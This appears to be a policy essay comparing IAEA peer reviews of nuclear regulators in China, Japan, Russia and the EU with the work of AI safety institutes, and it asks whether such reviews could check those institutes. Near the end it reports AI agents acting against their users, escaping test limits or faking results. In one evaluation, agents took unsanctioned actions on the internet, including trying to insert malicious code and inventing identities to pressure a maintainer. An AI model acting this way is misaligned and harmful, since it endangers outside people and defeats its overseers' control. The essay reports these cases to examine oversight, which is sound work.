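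So the regulator did approve a limit relevant to the leaking fuel, and the dispute was about which limit it was and what it protected. This matters because gas inside the cooling circuit harms nobody unless it escapes. The damage was evidently real but small, though an outsider could not check the NNSA's explanation without the approval document and the reasoning behind the limit. The IAEA said at the time that it had no indication of a radiological incident.

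EDF said in July that, under its practice in France, it would have shut the reactor down to examine the fuel and stop the damage from getting worse. The decision belonged to the Chinese operator, which shut the reactor down on 30 July to look for the cause and replace the damaged fuel. It restarted the reactor about a year later.

The shutdown doesn't show that the NNSA had been wrong to let the reactor run. Leaking fuel rods are a familiar problem, and a cautious operator can shut down well before it reaches a legal limit. But France and China evidently used different thresholds, and IAEA standards would not have settled which was right, because they require an operator to have limits and the regulator to approve them but don't specify the number. A review team could have confirmed that China had a proper procedure for setting the limit without judging whether the limit was too high.

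Reviewers had praised the NNSA for bringing the utilities together to exchange safety information. The Taishan episode is compatible with this praise because it concerned openness to the public. EDF had learned of the gases in October 2020, and the French regulator later expected it to take the experience into account before starting its own EPR at Flamanville, so professionals did share the lesson. People in Hong Kong and Macau, who live within about 130 km of the plant, learned of the gases from a leaked letter eight months after EDF did. By then, China's Nuclear Safety Law had for more than three years required operators to publish the safety status of their plants.

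Regulators probably don't hold press conferences about five leaking rods, and the NNSA's release of detailed figures within two days seems a respectable response. But the figures would have been more convincing if the NNSA had published them before it had an accusation to rebut.

### The Fukushima water and what persuades a rival

In the dispute over Fukushima's waste water, China, as a neighbouring country, had to decide whether to believe a review. Water that has cooled the melted reactors passes through a treatment system that removes most radioactive substances. The system can't remove tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, so TEPCO dilutes the treated water with seawater before releasing it into the Pacific.

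Japan asked the IAEA to review its plan to discharge treated water from the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant into the sea. In July 2023 the agency concluded that the plan was consistent with its safety standards and that the effect on people and the environment would be negligible. The discharge began on 24 August, and China banned all Japanese seafood on the same day.

China's rejection of the IAEA's review of Japan's plan looks inconsistent, since China had repeatedly cited favourable IAEA reviews of its own regulator. The Chinese government pointed out that the IAEA had reviewed only that plan, not alternatives such as storing the water for longer. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, wrote that the report was neither a recommendation nor an endorsement of the policy. China also complained that the samples came from TEPCO, and that the final report did not fully reflect the views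 of the international experts, one of whom was Chinese.

The complaint about samples was the strongest. TEPCO had a history of concealing problems, and even Japanese institutions didn't trust one another on Fukushima. *Lessons From Fukushima*, a comparison of four inquiries into the accident, found that the people behind each inquiry expected the others to be biased. A foreign government with less goodwill towards Japan was unlikely to trust Japanese data more. However, the IAEA's own laboratories and several national ones analysed samples and compared their results instead of simply accepting TEPCO's measurements. This goes well beyond what an IRRS team does when it interviews a regulator.

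More reviews of the same kind did not end the dispute. The fourth mission since the discharge began, from 26 to 30 May 2025, included seven outside experts from Argentina, Canada, South Korea, China, the United States, Vietnam and Russia. JAIF reported that they found nothing that failed to comply with the standards, the same conclusion as the earlier missions.

An agreement with Japan in September 2024 to extend the monitoring under the IAEA's supervision changed China's position. It let Chinese scientists help collect samples and analyse them in their own laboratories. They joined sampling at sea that October, and in early 2025 they sampled water at the plant before TEPCO diluted it. In June 2025 China reopened its market to seafood from most of Japan, but not from Fukushima and nine other prefectures. The Chinese customs authority cited the international monitoring and China's own samples,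 which had shown nothing abnormal.

A rival may therefore accept a conclusion it rejected from a review team once it has helped produce the evidence. Access to the samples also gave the Chinese government a way to change its policy without admitting that its earlier warnings had been exaggerated. The measurements coincided with a general improvement in relations with Japan, so it is difficult to say how much each contributed to the change.

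Later events suggest that China's relations with Japan mattered a lot. In November 2025 the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could justify a Japanese military response. Within two weeks China had stopped the seafood imports again. Japanese media reported that Chinese officials cited a need for further monitoring of the water, but no new finding about the water explains the timing. Joint sampling had removed China's best technical objection, but the Chinese government could still restrict trade to put pressure on Japan.

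### Russia's regulator and the charge of lending legitimacy

Critics of peer review worry that a government can use a polite report from an international agency to look better than it is. Russia is the hardest of these cases to defend.

The Russian regulator, Rostechnadzor, hosted its first IRRS mission in 2009 and a follow-up in 2013. The IAEA (2013) reported that Russia had lifted restrictions on how often and for how long inspectors could visit a plant, although the regulator still paid much less than the companies it supervised. Ramzi Jammal of Canada, who later led the 2016 follow-up in China, said Rostechnadzor had become "an effective independent regulator". His team included experts from Ukraine, the United Kingdom and the United States.

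Russian troops seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, the largest in Europe, in March 2022. *IAEA defends appointment of sanctioned Russian official despite Ukrainian and EU outcry* (Digges, 2026) reports that Russia's regulator, Rostechnadzor, has since issued Russian operating licences for three of the plant's six reactors, although the plant is internationally recognised as Ukrainian property. In its own account of consultations with the IAEA, Rostechnadzor says openly that its chairman, Alexander Trembitsky, reported on its supervision and licensing at Zaporizhzhia. Alongside the talks, he and the IAEA's Karine Herviou discussed preparations for a new IRRS mission to Russia.

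That mission ran from 25 October to 6 November 2026, and its reviewers called the regulator strong and independent. The Russian trade news site RusCable (2026) reported that 26 experts took part under Faizan Mansoor of Pakistan. They covered eleven subjects, including licensing and the review of safety cases, and planned visits to five operating facilities. They also discussed staffing and new technologies with their hosts, much as the 2025 team did in China. They identified five good practices and made recommendations, according to the Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty (2026).

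The team was quite different from the 2013 team. Its members came from 17 countries, including China, India, Japan, South Korea, Switzerland and Brazil, but not Ukraine, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada or France. At least seven of the 17 countries (China, India, Egypt, Turkey, Hungary, Bulgaria and Armenia) run or are building Russian-designed power reactors. A regulator whose country depends on Russian fuel and parts may not want to offend Moscow, but it also has an unusually good reason to find out whether Russian oversight is sound. Japan, South Korea and Switzerland have all imposed sanctions on Russia, so the team was not drawn only from countries friendly to it.

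A more serious problem is that the IAEA's standards treat independence mostly as freedom from the companies and ministries that want reactors to run. Rostechnadzor may well be independent of Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, in this sense. But when the Russian state took over Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant by force, Rostechnadzor supplied the licences. The review method has no good way of recording this. If the team had examined the licences as ordinary regulatory work, it would have seemed to recognise Russia's claim to the plant. Leaving them out would mean that a review of the regulator's independence ignored the decision that most obviously put it in doubt.

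Russian media were quick to publicise the result. Herviou told a press conference by video link that Russia complied with the IAEA's safety standards at a fairly high level. The news agency Prime (2026) reported this under a headline that Russia ensured the safety of its nuclear plants at a high level, although the team had not assessed the safety of Russia's reactors. The short report did not mention the team's recommendations. Alexander Novak, a deputy prime minister, said in his opening speech that Russia was building nuclear plants in several partner countries and helping them to set up their own regulators, which indicates why a reputation for safety is useful to Russia.

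Ten days after the mission ended, Grossi proposed Alexey Ferapontov, Rostechnadzor's deputy head, as an IAEA deputy director general. Ferapontov had been the regulator's acting chairman during the 2013 follow-up. Grossi approved the appointment within days, and Ferapontov was to arrive in Vienna in early 2027, according to Kommersant (2026), a Russian newspaper.

Ukraine had imposed sanctions on Ferapontov in 2023 over Zaporizhzhia. Its foreign and energy ministries demanded that Grossi reverse the decision, and argued that it violated the standards of integrity and independence in Article VII of the IAEA's Statute, as Interfax-Ukraine's *MFA, Energy Ministry express outrage over appointment of Russian official* reported. The European Union also objected. Grossi was then a candidate for Secretary-General of the United Nations, and the Ukrainian foreign ministry said that this made it especially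 important to remove doubts about political influence, according to UNN's *Grossi wants to appoint a Russian official to a senior position*. (Russia can veto candidates for that post in the Security Council.)

Grossi replied that he was appointing a person, not "a policy or rewarding a country", and that international civil servants must act independently of their governments. A Russian had held the post before. Ferapontov will run the Department of Nuclear Energy, but he will not be in charge of IRRS missions, which belong to Herviou's safety department. The Ukrainian statements criticise his appointment, not the mission's findings, and the timing does not prove that the two were connected. But outsiders judge the reviews partly by how much they trust the agency that organises them, and a government whose power plant is occupied has little reason to distinguish between the agency's departments.

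The best argument for reviewing Russia anyway is that its reactors run with or without a review. An accident there could spread radioactive material over its neighbours, and countries that buy Russian reactors rely on the Russian regulator's judgement of the design. If the IAEA reviewed only governments that behaved well, foreign regulators would lose what access they have to some of the systems they most need to understand. This justifies the visit, but the IAEA could do more about how hosts use the result, for instance by stating at the top of every press release which facilities and decisions the team did not look at.

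### Compulsory review in the European Union

China, Japan and Russia each decided when to invite reviewers. The members of the European Union gave up part of this choice in a nuclear safety directive they adopted in 2009 and strengthened in 2014, after Fukushima. At least once every ten years, each member must assess its own regulator and legal framework, invite an international peer review of them, and report the outcome to the other members and the European Commission, the EU's executive.

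The schedule seems to work. Lithuania and Italy each hosted an IRRS mission in 2016 and another in 2026, whereas China took fifteen years between full missions and Russia seventeen. Italy closed its last nuclear power plants around 1990, so its government would have had an easy excuse to postpone a review of what remains, mainly waste, old plants and the use of radiation in medicine and industry.

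The 2026 reviews also reached the public quickly. Lithuania's regulator published the full report on 20 July, less than two months after the reviewers left, according to VATESI's *Report of the IRRS mission to Lithuania published* (2026). Italy's regulator announced the main criticisms of its system within a day of the mission's end. As ANSA's *Nucleare, la Iaea riconosce i progressi dell'Italia e indica le sfide future* (2026) reported, the reviewers wanted Italy to give the regulator adequate resources, clarify who was responsible for the safe transport of radioactive material, and write more technical guides. Directives don't fully explain this speed, since both countries also have domestic habits of openness, but an obligation that applies to everyone makes it harder for a government to present hosting a review as proof of its confidence.

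The 2014 amendment added a different kind of review. Every six years, the member states choose one technical topic, assess it nationally and then examine one another's results, with the Commission as an observer. They started with the ageing of reactors in 2017 and moved on to fire protection in 2023. Because all the regulators answer the same questions, readers can compare countries, which IRRS reports don't allow. The states must also plan follow-up measures and publish the results. A government must invite an international peer review without undue delay if an accident forces it to take emergency measures outside a plant.

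Much remains voluntary under the directive. The ten-yearly review must cover the "relevant segments" of the national system, which leaves the host some room to decide what is relevant. The directive doesn't require the IAEA to conduct the review, although in practice member states use the IRRS. Most importantly, it doesn't make the reviewers' recommendations binding. The Commission could take a government to court for breaching EU law if it never invited a review, but a government that hosted one and ignored half the advice might not be breaking any law.

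But the two can overlap, because the same directive requires member states to keep the regulator separate from the promotion of nuclear power and to give it enough money and staff. If reviewers report that a regulator lacks resources, as they did in Italy, the Commission could use their finding in court as evidence that the state has broken the directive itself, whereas NISA's critics in Japan had no such court to go to.

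### Candour, follow-through and political use

The most damaging information in these cases came from outside the review missions. The Diet's commission learned about NISA's relationship with TEPCO through hearings, using powers that parliament had given it. The problem at Taishan became public because someone leaked a company's letter seeking an export waiver. The occupation of Zaporizhzhia was public knowledge without any investigation. Reviewers do find real weaknesses, such as Japan's rigid inspections, but mostly ones that the host can discuss without much embarrassment. A regulator that is too close to its industry may not see that closeness as a weakness, and will then leave it out of its self-assessment.

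Whether a country acts on reviewers' advice seems to depend more on its situation than on the quality of the advice. Japan didn't address the inspection problem until an accident had destroyed the old regulator's reputation. China's government wrote its safety law after the same accident. The European rules can guarantee that reviewers return, which helps by giving the regulator a deadline, but they can't make it willing to act between visits.

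Governments quote the reviews that favour them and dispute those that favour a rival. The IAEA can reduce the damage by stating precisely what a review covers. It was fairly precise about the Fukushima water, but China still disputed the result. Letting China take its own samples worked better for a while, but it is much easier to let a foreign government sample seawater than to let it test for itself whether a regulator is independent.

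These cases are not a fair sample, since they are well known because something went wrong or governments quarrelled. A review that quietly led a regulator to fix a dangerous gap would not have made the news. The cases therefore can't show how often reviews miss serious problems or how many accidents reviews have helped to prevent. They also mix reviews of regulators with the Fukushima water review, in which the IAEA could measure radioactivity directly. Even the Japanese case shows only that a captured regulator can receive a favourable review. Finding out whether reviewed regulators are captured less often than others would take a comparison across many countries, including ones that never invited a mission.

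## What AI safety institutes do and who checks their work now

Most AI safety institutes, unlike a nuclear regulator, cannot refuse a licence or send in inspectors against an operator's wishes. They test frontier AI models with the developers' permission, and a developer that dislikes the results can usually release the model anyway. The institutes still have some influence because few other outsiders can examine a model before its release.

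### Britain's institute

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). Its staff measure how well new models can do dangerous things, such as hacking into a network, and look for ways around developers' safeguards. Under voluntary agreements, it receives models before release, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Developers also let it switch off some safety filters, because testing the filtered version might measure the filters rather than the model.

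In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities but point out that it has no legal power to make a company share a model. In September 2026 there were reports that the White House had asked the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed the models. AISI said in a letter that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the company's Mythos 5.1 model.

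On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. It isn't clear how much access the institute had lost in the meantime. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported that the Trump administration had blocked all testers outside the United States, but The Indian Express noted that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss. Either way, a foreign government apparently interrupted some of the institute's work through a request to private companies.

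The government is considering stronger powers. When Narayan presented his plans, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, objected that they contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI threats*). Within two weeks, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) described a new clause in a cybersecurity bill that would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed the lack of statutory access to models among ten gaps in British regulation.

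The clause in the bill is not yet law, and even if it passes, it might be hard to use against a Californian company whose own government had told it to refuse. It could also change AISI's relationship with developers, who may be more willing to give a model without safeguards to a tester that cannot punish them. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow louder.

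AISI publishes testing tools, guidance for other evaluators and research on trends in frontier AI. Developers include some of its findings on particular models in the reports they publish with new releases. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found that several vulnerabilities were credited to AISI, and none to its American counterpart, in OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models.

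### The American centre

The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest name reflects an order of 29 September 2026, in which President Donald Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". For now the two terms have the same legal meaning, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name* (2026).

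The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the centre's mandate, which is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also looks for hidden backdoors in "adversary" systems, opposes unnecessary foreign regulation of American technology, and helps to secure US dominance of international standards.

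An IAEA team would probably ask about this combination of tasks, although the IAEA's requirement to keep regulation separate from promotion would not strictly apply because the centre isn't a regulator. A foreign institute still has good reason to ask whether a body with this mandate would report a weakness in an American model as readily as one in a Chinese model.

The centre has had good access to American models. It signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued under revised terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with reduced safeguards or none, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National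 Security Testing With Google DeepMind*.

In June Trump ordered a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, decides which models the process covers. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing, as Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) explains. Officials told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while they put the order into effect, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

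The halt was only partial. In July NIST (2026) published the centre's assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that in the autumn the centre and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing. The restriction may apply mainly to assessments of American models, although two publications are weak evidence for that.

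The centre's independence looks weaker than its access. In April the White House removed a new director after four days. His successor resigned a few months later, and the head of NIST is now acting director. According to two anonymous former officials cited by the Associated Press in November, the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House*, 2026). Some critics fear the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre money and attention.

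An outside reviewer might learn of an informal reporting line like this only if someone on the staff volunteered the information.

The centre also has little influence and little money. Transformer reported that the centre was only peripherally involved when the administration restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and that neither federal agencies nor developers are legally obliged to listen to it. The Associated Press puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. Transformer, which also counts part of a federal loan, puts it at $15 million, or a little over a sixth. Both put AISI's budget at between $80 million and $90 million.

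### Asian institutes and the European regulator

Singapore's institute is part of Nanyang Technological University, Japan's is part of a government agency for information technology, and South Korea's is part of a state-funded electronics research institute. All three test and research AI, but none can license or ban a model. Singapore and Japan have helped lead international tests, and much of what they publish from that work is about testing methods. For example, Singapore's institute recently wrote about how to test a complete AI system, including the software around the model, in conditions that resemble real use.

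The EU's AI Office has much stronger powers. It is part of the European Commission, which has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

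A company can legally refuse to give AISI a model, but it risks a fine if it refuses the AI Office. The AI Office has had these powers for only a few months, so there is little evidence of how it will use them. In principle, it resembles the NNSA more than the other bodies do, and the questions an IRRS mission asks about legal authority and independence from industry would need few changes to apply to it.

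### Joint tests

The institutes already compare some of their work. In November 2024 they formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. After a meeting in San Diego in 2025, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

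Its first three joint tests became steadily more ambitious.

| Date | Who took part | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
| October to November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | One model on three public benchmarks |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom (leading), with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea | How well models follow safety rules in different languages |
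| July 2025 | The same nine | How agents handle sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity tasks |

In the first exercise, three teams tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model from the American company Meta that anyone can download. The benchmarks tested school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in several languages, not whether the model was dangerous. The teams met every week and recorded their own choices to learn how those choices affected the results, as Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* describes.

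Two such choices are how much randomness to allow in the model's answers and how long those answers may be. If one team cuts the model off before it finishes a calculation, that team records a wrong answer where another team testing the same model records a right one. The network also ran the tests on two software platforms to see how well the institutes' tools could work together.

The second exercise dealt with safety more directly. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), the aim was to develop a better shared method for testing models across many languages. A developer may have trained a model to refuse dangerous requests mainly in English, so an institute that tests only in English could overestimate how safe the model is in other languages.

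The third exercise concerned agents, which are AI systems that plan and use tools to carry out their plans. The Australian department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) covers leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Agents are harder to score than chatbots. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher quoted by the Associated Press, gives the example of an agent that books the right flight but makes a serious mistake in the process. If two institutes checked only the booking, they would agree that the agent had succeeded, and both would miss the mistake.

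The United States took part in the first exercise, but the Australian department's account of the second and the network's account of the third do not list it as a participant. It remains a member of the network. Most of the leading developers are American, so the institute closest to them was missing from the two exercises that dealt most directly with safety.

Joint tests are more like the laboratory comparisons in the Fukushima water dispute than like an IRRS mission. They can show that two institutes get different results from the same model and help the institutes find out why, but they can't show whether an institute has enough qualified staff or whether officials have softened its findings before publication.

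The network has also begun to write common guidance. Its members completed their first document on best practice when they met in Seoul in July 2026. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the document covers how to choose a test that fits its purpose, make results comparable, draw out a model's full abilities, and keep proper records. It is a modest equivalent of an IAEA safety guide, but the network, as AISI describes it, has no counterpart to the IRRS.

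Canada's institute recommends that evaluators openly state the purpose and methods of a test but withhold details that could help an attacker, such as cyber or biological test data. A review of an institute would face the same difficulty as an IPPAS mission in deciding how much to disclose.

### China outside the network

China isn't a member of the network. Its closest counterpart to an AI safety institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a group of universities, research institutes and laboratories that presented itself internationally in February 2025. The association represents Chinese experts in discussions abroad but has no regulatory powers, which remain with government bodies. Its member organisations do most of the research and testing and publish under their own names.

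In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. The channel could be useful if, for instance, an AI agent from one country broke into computers in the other. It would not let either country's testers examine how the other's testers work.

The American centre tests Chinese models, and it doesn't need Beijing's permission when the developer has released the model for anyone to download, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.2. NIST reported that this model may be harder to hijack or to trick into breaking its rules than the other downloadable Chinese models it had tested, but that people who run such a model themselves can get around the safeguards anyway. The partly favourable finding is a small sign that rivalry with China did not entirely determine what the centre reported.

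Chinese testers can't do the same with an unreleased American model. Neither country has invited the other's testers to examine its institute, but an American was on the IAEA team that reviewed China's NNSA in 2025.

### Audits of the companies

Most of the new checks announced in 2026 apply to AI developers. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. In the White House accord of 29 September, six technology companies made voluntary commitments on internal controls and audits. Illinois has put audits of developers into law. These evaluators and auditors would examine companies' safety practices, not the competence of AISI or the American centre.

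The company checks have their own weaknesses. Large developers can limit outside evaluators' access or stop using them, the Associated Press notes. During a test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier AI, then proposed that outsiders lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. METR had documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior*.

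According to Transformer, a bill drafted in the US Congress would have the American centre license private auditors of AI developers. Companies would have to hire one but would not have to follow its advice. If the bill became law, a mistake by the centre about one auditor could affect every company that auditor examined, which would strengthen the case for reviewing the centre itself.

The institutes face some scrutiny now. The Commons committee has examined Britain's arrangements, and in August members of Congress began asking why the American centre had stopped publishing. Legislators are well placed to ask about budgets and political interference, but most can't judge whether a test was well designed. Developers often can, because they know their models better than anyone else, but they have an interest in disputing unfavourable results.

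### Nineteen actions outside the test

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a research system. They traced it to one of AISI's own evaluations, in which agents had to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, it had run the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

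In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several online identities to pressure the person who had to approve it. That person refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on people being alert.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5's actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. This is not a reliable estimate of how often the model would behave this way, because the test conditions were unusual and the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, which makes the repeated runs hard to interpret.

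Some of AISI's own decisions contributed to the incident. It had given the agents open internet access to download tools and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Because of a mistake in the instructions, some agents concluded that they could not solve the task within its intended limits, though others misbehaved with correct instructions. AISI had not told the agents not to deceive people. It had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models, and it admitted that it did not reconsider that decision quickly enough as models improved.

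Staff stopped the runs within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had started three days earlier, on 25 July. AISI had not set up monitoring of the agents as they worked, so it relied on its general network security to detect the problem. It is now adding such monitoring, limiting internet access, checking that tasks are solvable and reviewing past evaluations for similar behaviour.

AISI's account is unusually frank about its mistakes, but in it AISI also describes itself as "a capable organisation with strong safety practices". That could be true despite the mistakes, but the judgement would be more credible from someone outside the institute. AISI says it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so an outside reviewer might start by asking who approved the exception and why.

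The network's new guidance might not have prevented the incident, because none of its four subjects, as AISI summarises them, is about stopping an agent from acting outside the test. Nuclear regulators mostly examine facilities that others operate. AISI runs the models itself, sometimes with their protections removed, so its containment needs checking as much as its measurements do.

AISI plans an independent review by METR, but the two had not agreed on its scope when AISI published its account. METR has asked for broad access in investigations at AI companies, including being able to run the models involved and study their training data. AISI can give METR access to its own records and staff, but the models belong to Anthropic and OpenAI. A review of a government institute might therefore need the consent of the companies whose models the institute tests.

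## Whether peer review missions would work for AI safety institutes

METR's planned review of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) would be a one-off review by a private organisation after something had gone wrong. Peer review on the nuclear model, which people who call for "an IAEA for AI" rarely have in mind, would be more regular. Staff of foreign institutes would visit at the host government's invitation, compare the institute's work with an agreed text, and return later to see what it had done about their advice.

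### Inspectors or advisers

The IAEA's safeguards inspections are separate from its advisory missions, such as the IRRS. An AI version of safeguards would look for treaty violations, such as a company secretly training a forbidden model. An AI version of the IRRS would assess whether a government's own testers were competent and independent, and it could start without a treaty.

Most proposals for an "IAEA for AI" are about verification. LawAI's *International AI Institutions* sorts proposals for new international bodies into seven models, and according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), the IAEA is one of the most frequent examples of the model that enforces standards or restrictions. Wasil's *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (2024) names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, among those who have looked to the agency, and discusses inspections like the agency's as a way to check compliance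 with future agreements on advanced AI. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Brundage wants a body with access to the largest data centres, where companies train and run their models, and enough credibility that nearly every government accepts its account of the facts.

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI equivalents of 24 IAEA safeguards tools. A public database of news, publications and leaks about AI development seemed highly feasible, and voluntary reporting by companies moderately so. Compulsory inventories of data-centre hardware scored low for feasibility because no existing international body could demand them.

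Critics of the idea are also mostly thinking of verification. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), most analyses stress the profound differences between AI and nuclear technology. Wasil points out that the IAEA can't punish a state that breaks its obligations, and has to rely on the UN Security Council and the major powers. These problems hardly affect an advisory mission, which doesn't have to prove violations or impose penalties. Its weakness is that the host can welcome the review but do very little in response, as Japan did after 2007.

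A few proposals fall in between. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests an agency that would grow out of the network of institutes and monitor how each country regulates frontier AI. Under a further agreement, a country without a certified system of regulation could not import advanced AI chips. The agency would examine roughly what an IRRS team examines, but a bad result would carry a heavy penalty. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a treaty under which a network of institutes would oversee audits of AI developers and could pause development. With the institutes holding that much power, it would be much more important to know whether they did their work well.

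In September 2026 the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, also proposed an international institution to set standards and help with verification (Anews, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026). Støre compared it to the IAEA. The following month around 400 scientists, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked for a body to set containment standards, which are rules for keeping a dangerous model away from outside systems, and to keep a register of serious incidents (Report.az, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, 2026).

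Nobody seems to have published a proposal for IRRS-style reviews of the institutes themselves. One may well exist in such a large literature, but the idea isn't prominent. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) come fairly close in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, where they urge the network's members to work towards consensus on some safety practices. Reviewers would need agreed practices to compare an institute against.

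### What an invitation makes possible

The best argument for peer review is that a government can agree to it without giving up any authority. The government decides when the reviewers come, which parts of the institute they see and what to do with their advice. This matters now because President Trump has said he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence", according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, and one of the American centre's tasks is to oppose unnecessary foreign regulation. A treaty letting foreigners inspect American data centres is therefore unlikely. The centre could more easily accept a visit from eight foreign testers that it had invited and whose advice it could ignore.

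Invited reviews have also brought together experts from rival countries, whose regulators can evidently still discuss inspection plans. The team that reviewed China's NNSA in 2025 included experts from the United States and Russia, three years after Russia invaded Ukraine and six years after the United States restricted nuclear exports to one of China's largest operators.

The self-assessment might be useful even without a visit from reviewers. After the incident in July 2026, AISI admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider its agents' internet access. A questionnaire on when the institute last reviewed each of its containment decisions, and who signed the review, could have prompted someone to look at this in the spring. Institutes could write such a questionnaire themselves and answer it in private, but it is harder to put off when foreign colleagues are going to read the answers.

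Reviewers could also help an institute make its case to its own government, as the 2010 team did for the NNSA by recommending a stronger regulator inside the ministry. If foreign testers found that the poorly funded American centre had too few people to test the models it received, its director could show Congress the finding. In Britain, reviewers could support the parliamentary committee's complaint that AISI has no legal right to see a model. Governments differ in how much they care about foreign opinion, though, and the current White House probably cares less than the Chinese government did in 2010.

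The workload looks manageable. With three missions a year, each of the international network's ten members could host one every three or four years. Teams of eight would require 24 reviewers a year, or two or three from each member. Each reviewer would spend about two weeks in the host country, plus several weeks reading and writing. This would be a real burden for a small institute, but much lighter than that of the IAEA's programme, which uses teams of up to 21.

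### What reviewers would compare an institute with

An IRRS team can tell a government that it falls short of a numbered requirement that the IAEA's member states have approved. AI has no comparable set of requirements. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) reported that standards organisations had concentrated on terminology and, more recently, on management processes, and that more work was needed on how to measure and test AI systems. The main international standards process is slow, and its committees typically revise a standard only every five years.

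The science behind the tests is also unsettled. Scholefield and colleagues note that changing the wording of a prompt can significantly change a model's score, and that AISI has said its tests cannot certify a system as safe. They also cite a researcher named Righetti, who argues that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous, because answering questions about biology is much easier than helping a novice make a weapon.

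Peer reviewers therefore couldn't tell an institute whether its biology test measures danger. But an IRRS team doesn't settle questions like that either, such as whether the limit on radioactive gas at Taishan was too high. It can check whether an organisation has suitable procedures, follows them and employs people who understand them.

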